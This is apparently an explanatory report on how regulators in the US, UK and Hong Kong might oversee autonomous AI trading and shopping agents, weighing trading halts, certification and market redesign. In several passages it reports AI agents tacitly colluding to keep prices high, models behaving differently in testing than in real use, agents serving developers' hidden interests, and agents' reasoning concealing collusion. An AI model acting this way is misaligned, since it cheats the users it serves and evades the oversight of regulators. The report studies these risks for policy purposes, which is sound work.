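The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American derivatives, which are contracts such as futures whose value depends on the price of something else. It scheduled a public forum on autonomous trading agents for 28 October 2026. One session was to cover whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The other was to cover how advanced AI might change trading, pricing and oversight. The agenda included no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). CFTC chairman Michael Selig had said in May that the commission might introduce rules on how exchanges and other firms it regulates use AI, according to Corso's *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May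 Be On The Horizon* (2026).

The Bank of England has said more, though it too has made no new rule for trading agents. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" on 11 November (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 2026). According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of offers to trade. Hall had already raised collusion and volatility in a 2024 speech. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reports that he also told heads of trading at the time that they would be responsible if anything went wrong.

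The Bank's view of its own rules seems to have shifted during 2026. In April, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". By June, she said the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". A news report carried by Euronext contrasted this statement with years of insistence that existing frameworks were enough.

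Hong Kong's securities regulator plans principles-based guidance that maintains human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically check everything an agent does. The two positions may be compatible, since a firm can hold a manager accountable for an agent's trades without having the manager approve each one.

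MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that some firms want rules that depend on how independently an agent acts. According to the law firm Ashurst, the four British regulators have sketched a five-level scale for this, from "tool" to "autonomous actor". If strict duties began at one of these levels, the admissions example suggests that firms would cluster just below it. A firm could add an "approve" button that an employee presses every time without checking, and its agent might then count as an assistant.

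The *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) describes a draft US bill for agents that have access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards. The bill would require these agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means putting the person's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must do for a client.

### Trading halts and order limits

Many proposals for AI agents build on the safeguards that stock markets already have against sudden failures. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Exchanges then introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. At 20% the market closes until the next day. The pause is meant to give people time to find out what has happened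 and decide whether to buy.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The index never fell far enough to halt trading, so exchanges added price limits for individual shares. If a large company's share has averaged 100 over the past five minutes, for example, nobody may normally trade it below 95 or above 105. If the price is stuck at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

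Order limits apply earlier, before an order reaches the exchange. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires American brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes. These limits work only if the firm has built them properly. On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer requests. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

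A trading halt can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the fourth trading day, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

Breeden says researchers could explore whether markets full of AI agents need a market-wide way to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a crash. *AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, recommends stronger circuit breakers and changes to how much capital and easily sold assets financial firms must hold. If firms have more of their own money in reserve, fewer of them have to sell when prices fall.

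It isn't clear what a pause would do for AI agents. A pause helps people partly because they come back with different opinions. Five minutes is a long time for software, but agents built on one model might spend it reaching the same conclusion again. In that case, the pause would be useful mainly because it lets people switch the agents off or step in as buyers.

None of these safeguards would catch tacit collusion. They react to sudden moves and suspicious orders, so a steady price would not trigger them, however high it is.

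### Testing the agents or changing the market

Some researchers would rather test agents before they enter a market than keep rewriting the market's rules. Riemer and colleagues argue from their pricing experiments that certification should be compulsory. Hall also leans towards keeping the existing rules; the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports that he pointed to the established rules for human traders and the need to apply them successfully to AI agents.

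The best argument for certification is that it stops a bad agent before it does harm and places the burden on the firm that wants to use it, whereas a rule change burdens everyone, including people who have never used an agent. A regulator that adjusts its rules after every new model can also be pushed into a rule that favours one side, as in the "Poisoned Apple" example.

The idea has precedents. Since 2018, European exchanges have had to make members certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a stronger power, to inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena. Trading firms objected, partly because the code is their most valuable secret, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. An inspector would learn much less from a language model's source code. Hadfield and Koh point out that machine learning routinely makes agents'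 goals and behavior opaque, even to their builders.

Inspectors would therefore have to watch what an agent does, and that depends on which other agents it meets. With 20 approved models, there are 210 possible combinations of agents in a market with two sellers, including those where both use the same model, and 1,540 in a market with three. The instructions matter too, since GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price only when its prompt forbade collusion. A certificate for the model alone would mean little if an owner could delete that instruction the next day. Breeden also worries that some models behave differently in testing than in real use.

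Supporters of certification could reply that drug regulators don't test every combination of drugs either. Those regulators approve each drug on reasonable evidence, then watch for bad interactions and withdraw the drug if necessary. A regulator of AI agents could likewise test agents against a standard set of opponents, approve the instructions together with the model, and keep checking prices afterwards.

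The case for redesigning markets is that a good rule works regardless of how an agent makes its decisions. A batch auction removes most of the reward for speed whether a person, a simple program or a language model sends the order, so nobody has to inspect the sender. If Inverso and colleagues are right that agents may learn whatever a market's rules reward, even a certified agent could misbehave in a badly designed market.

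AI agents may also make better designs practical. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. For example, a market could ask each buyer to rank 200 possible combinations of price, delivery date and quality. Few people would put up with that, but an agent could do it in seconds if it knew what its owner wanted, which was the hard part in Project Swap.

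A redesign solves only the problem its designers had in mind. Auctions can protect market makers from snipers, but learning programs have also colluded in auctions. Those who could adopt a better design may also profit from the old one, as stock exchanges do. A regulator with power over firms, by contrast, can require a test without persuading an exchange to change its business.

Certification seems better suited to failures like Knight's, where one faulty program does damage regardless of how others act. It works less well against tacit collusion, because each agent could pass a test alone and the harm would appear only when two of them interacted.

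### How fast agents adapt

AI agents will probably find workarounds faster than baseball players did. Within weeks, shortstops had moved as close to second base as the new rule allowed, but batters were still finding uses for their timeouts three years later. The GPT-4 agents that kept prices high ran for only 300 periods, and an online shop that changes its prices every hour would get through that many in less than two weeks.

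The agents also improve while officials are drafting. Breeden cites estimates that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the later pace, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a year spent writing a rule. A test of a draft rule could therefore go out of date quickly, although the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean better workarounds.

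John Lothian News reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, asked the CFTC to encourage the government to let AI companies release new models as soon as they can, arguing that this would reduce risk to markets. He mentioned hacking, and he may be right about that. But if the results of Shapira and colleagues carry over to real markets, regulators would also have to recheck their rules more often if models were released faster.

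Rule-makers also gain something from speed. MLB needed years of minor-league games to find the loophole in its pitch clock. The Bank of England is already working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate what makes agents herd, or all buy or sell together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank of England's tests would focus on herding. A regulator could use a similar simulation to have thousands of agents search a draft rule for loopholes overnight. This would help only if the agents could do more than set a price. On balance, faster adaptation probably still makes repair harder, because the rule-maker must get a law or rule approved after the simulation ends.

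### Many agents built on one model

Baseball teams copy each other, but each has its own analysts, and they don't all make the same mistake on the same day, as AI agents at different firms might. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections across the financial system. The report also examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

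Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents, and each agent has a 2% chance of misreading a news report and selling. If the agents err independently, about 20 of them sell after each report, and almost never as many as 50. If they all rely on one model and make the same error, usually none of them sells, but after one report in 50 all 1,000 do. The average number of sellers is 20 in both cases, so a regulator that looked only at how often each firm makes mistakes would see no difference.

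Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that researchers at the European Central Bank also saw a risk of instability if AI systems' expectations diverge.

A shared model could make repair easier. MLB would have had to persuade 30 teams to end the infield shift without a ban, but if one model leads 1,000 firms to overcharge, its developer might correct them all with a single update. Nobody has tried this in a market. It would require a regulator with authority over the developer, and financial regulators mainly supervise the firms that use the model. A bad update would also reach all 1,000 firms at once.

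### Who the actor is

Anyone at a baseball game can see where the shortstop stands, and the London exchange's records showed which firm had sent each message. But when an AI agent trades, the responsible party could be its owner, the company that built the model, or the broker that passed on the order. elmerdata's *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* describes 13 questions that eight members of Congress sent to the SEC in June 2026 about investors who hand their accounts to agents. One was whether a broker can escape its duties by calling the agent a third-party tool that the customer chose to connect.

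The agent may not even be working for its owner. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve along with its user's. If a travel-booking agent chooses a more expensive hotel, it may have misunderstood the customer, or its developer may earn a commission from the hotel.

Large trading firms are the easier case because they already trade through identified accounts, and Hall has said who will answer for the result. Shopping agents will probably be harder to trace, because one person could run hundreds of them under different names, just as one spammer runs hundreds of websites. Intent is harder to establish in both cases. FIFA could punish an own goal because the player's purpose was obvious, but an agent's written reasoning has proved a poor guide to whether it is colluding.

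### Who makes the rules

A sports league controls nearly everything in its games. Google controls its own rankings, though the dispute in Europe has left it enforcing one spam policy in two ways. No single body has such control over AI agents. If an agent buys a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York, the CFTC oversees the futures purchase and the SEC oversees the fund purchase. If the agent then books a holiday in London, several of the British regulators that signed the October statement may also be involved.

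Gaps between these bodies make workarounds easier. The banks Kane describes moved business to wherever the rules were weakest, and an agent can do that faster because it can deal on many platforms at once. Ashurst notes that British and EU rules on AI are diverging, which will affect how firms operating in both places comply. MLex reports that firms have asked the British regulators to coordinate. Breeden also calls for cooperation through the Financial Stability Board, an international body set up after the 2008 financial crisis.

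Having more than one rule-maker, however, makes it possible to compare the effects of different rules. Economists could study speed bumps this way only because some exchanges had them and others did not. If prices fall under California's law but do not change in a similar state without one, other legislatures will have better evidence than a single worldwide rule could have given them. The comparison would be weak if sellers used the same software settings in both states.

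### Whether anyone can see the harm

The harm from a weak shopping agent is much harder to see than the length of a baseball game, which anyone can time, and the people in Project Deal didn't notice it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) similarly warns of "invisible harm" because developers may steer agents towards their own interests, and no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. The brief recommends a legal duty of loyalty, at least in areas such as finance and health care. That would give cheated customers grounds to complain, but they would first have to find out that they had been cheated.

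Stocker and Lehr conclude that governing these markets will depend on building systems that can measure how well agents serve their users. This could be easier than measuring search spam, because an agent can keep a record of every offer it saw and declined. Nobody could replay the 2022 baseball season without the shift, but a regulator could rerun a purchase with another agent, or give the same agent the same request 1,000 times and change only which hotel pays its developer a commission.

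These methods need access to records that outsiders don't have today. Without that access, researchers would have to judge results from the outside, as those who study Google do.
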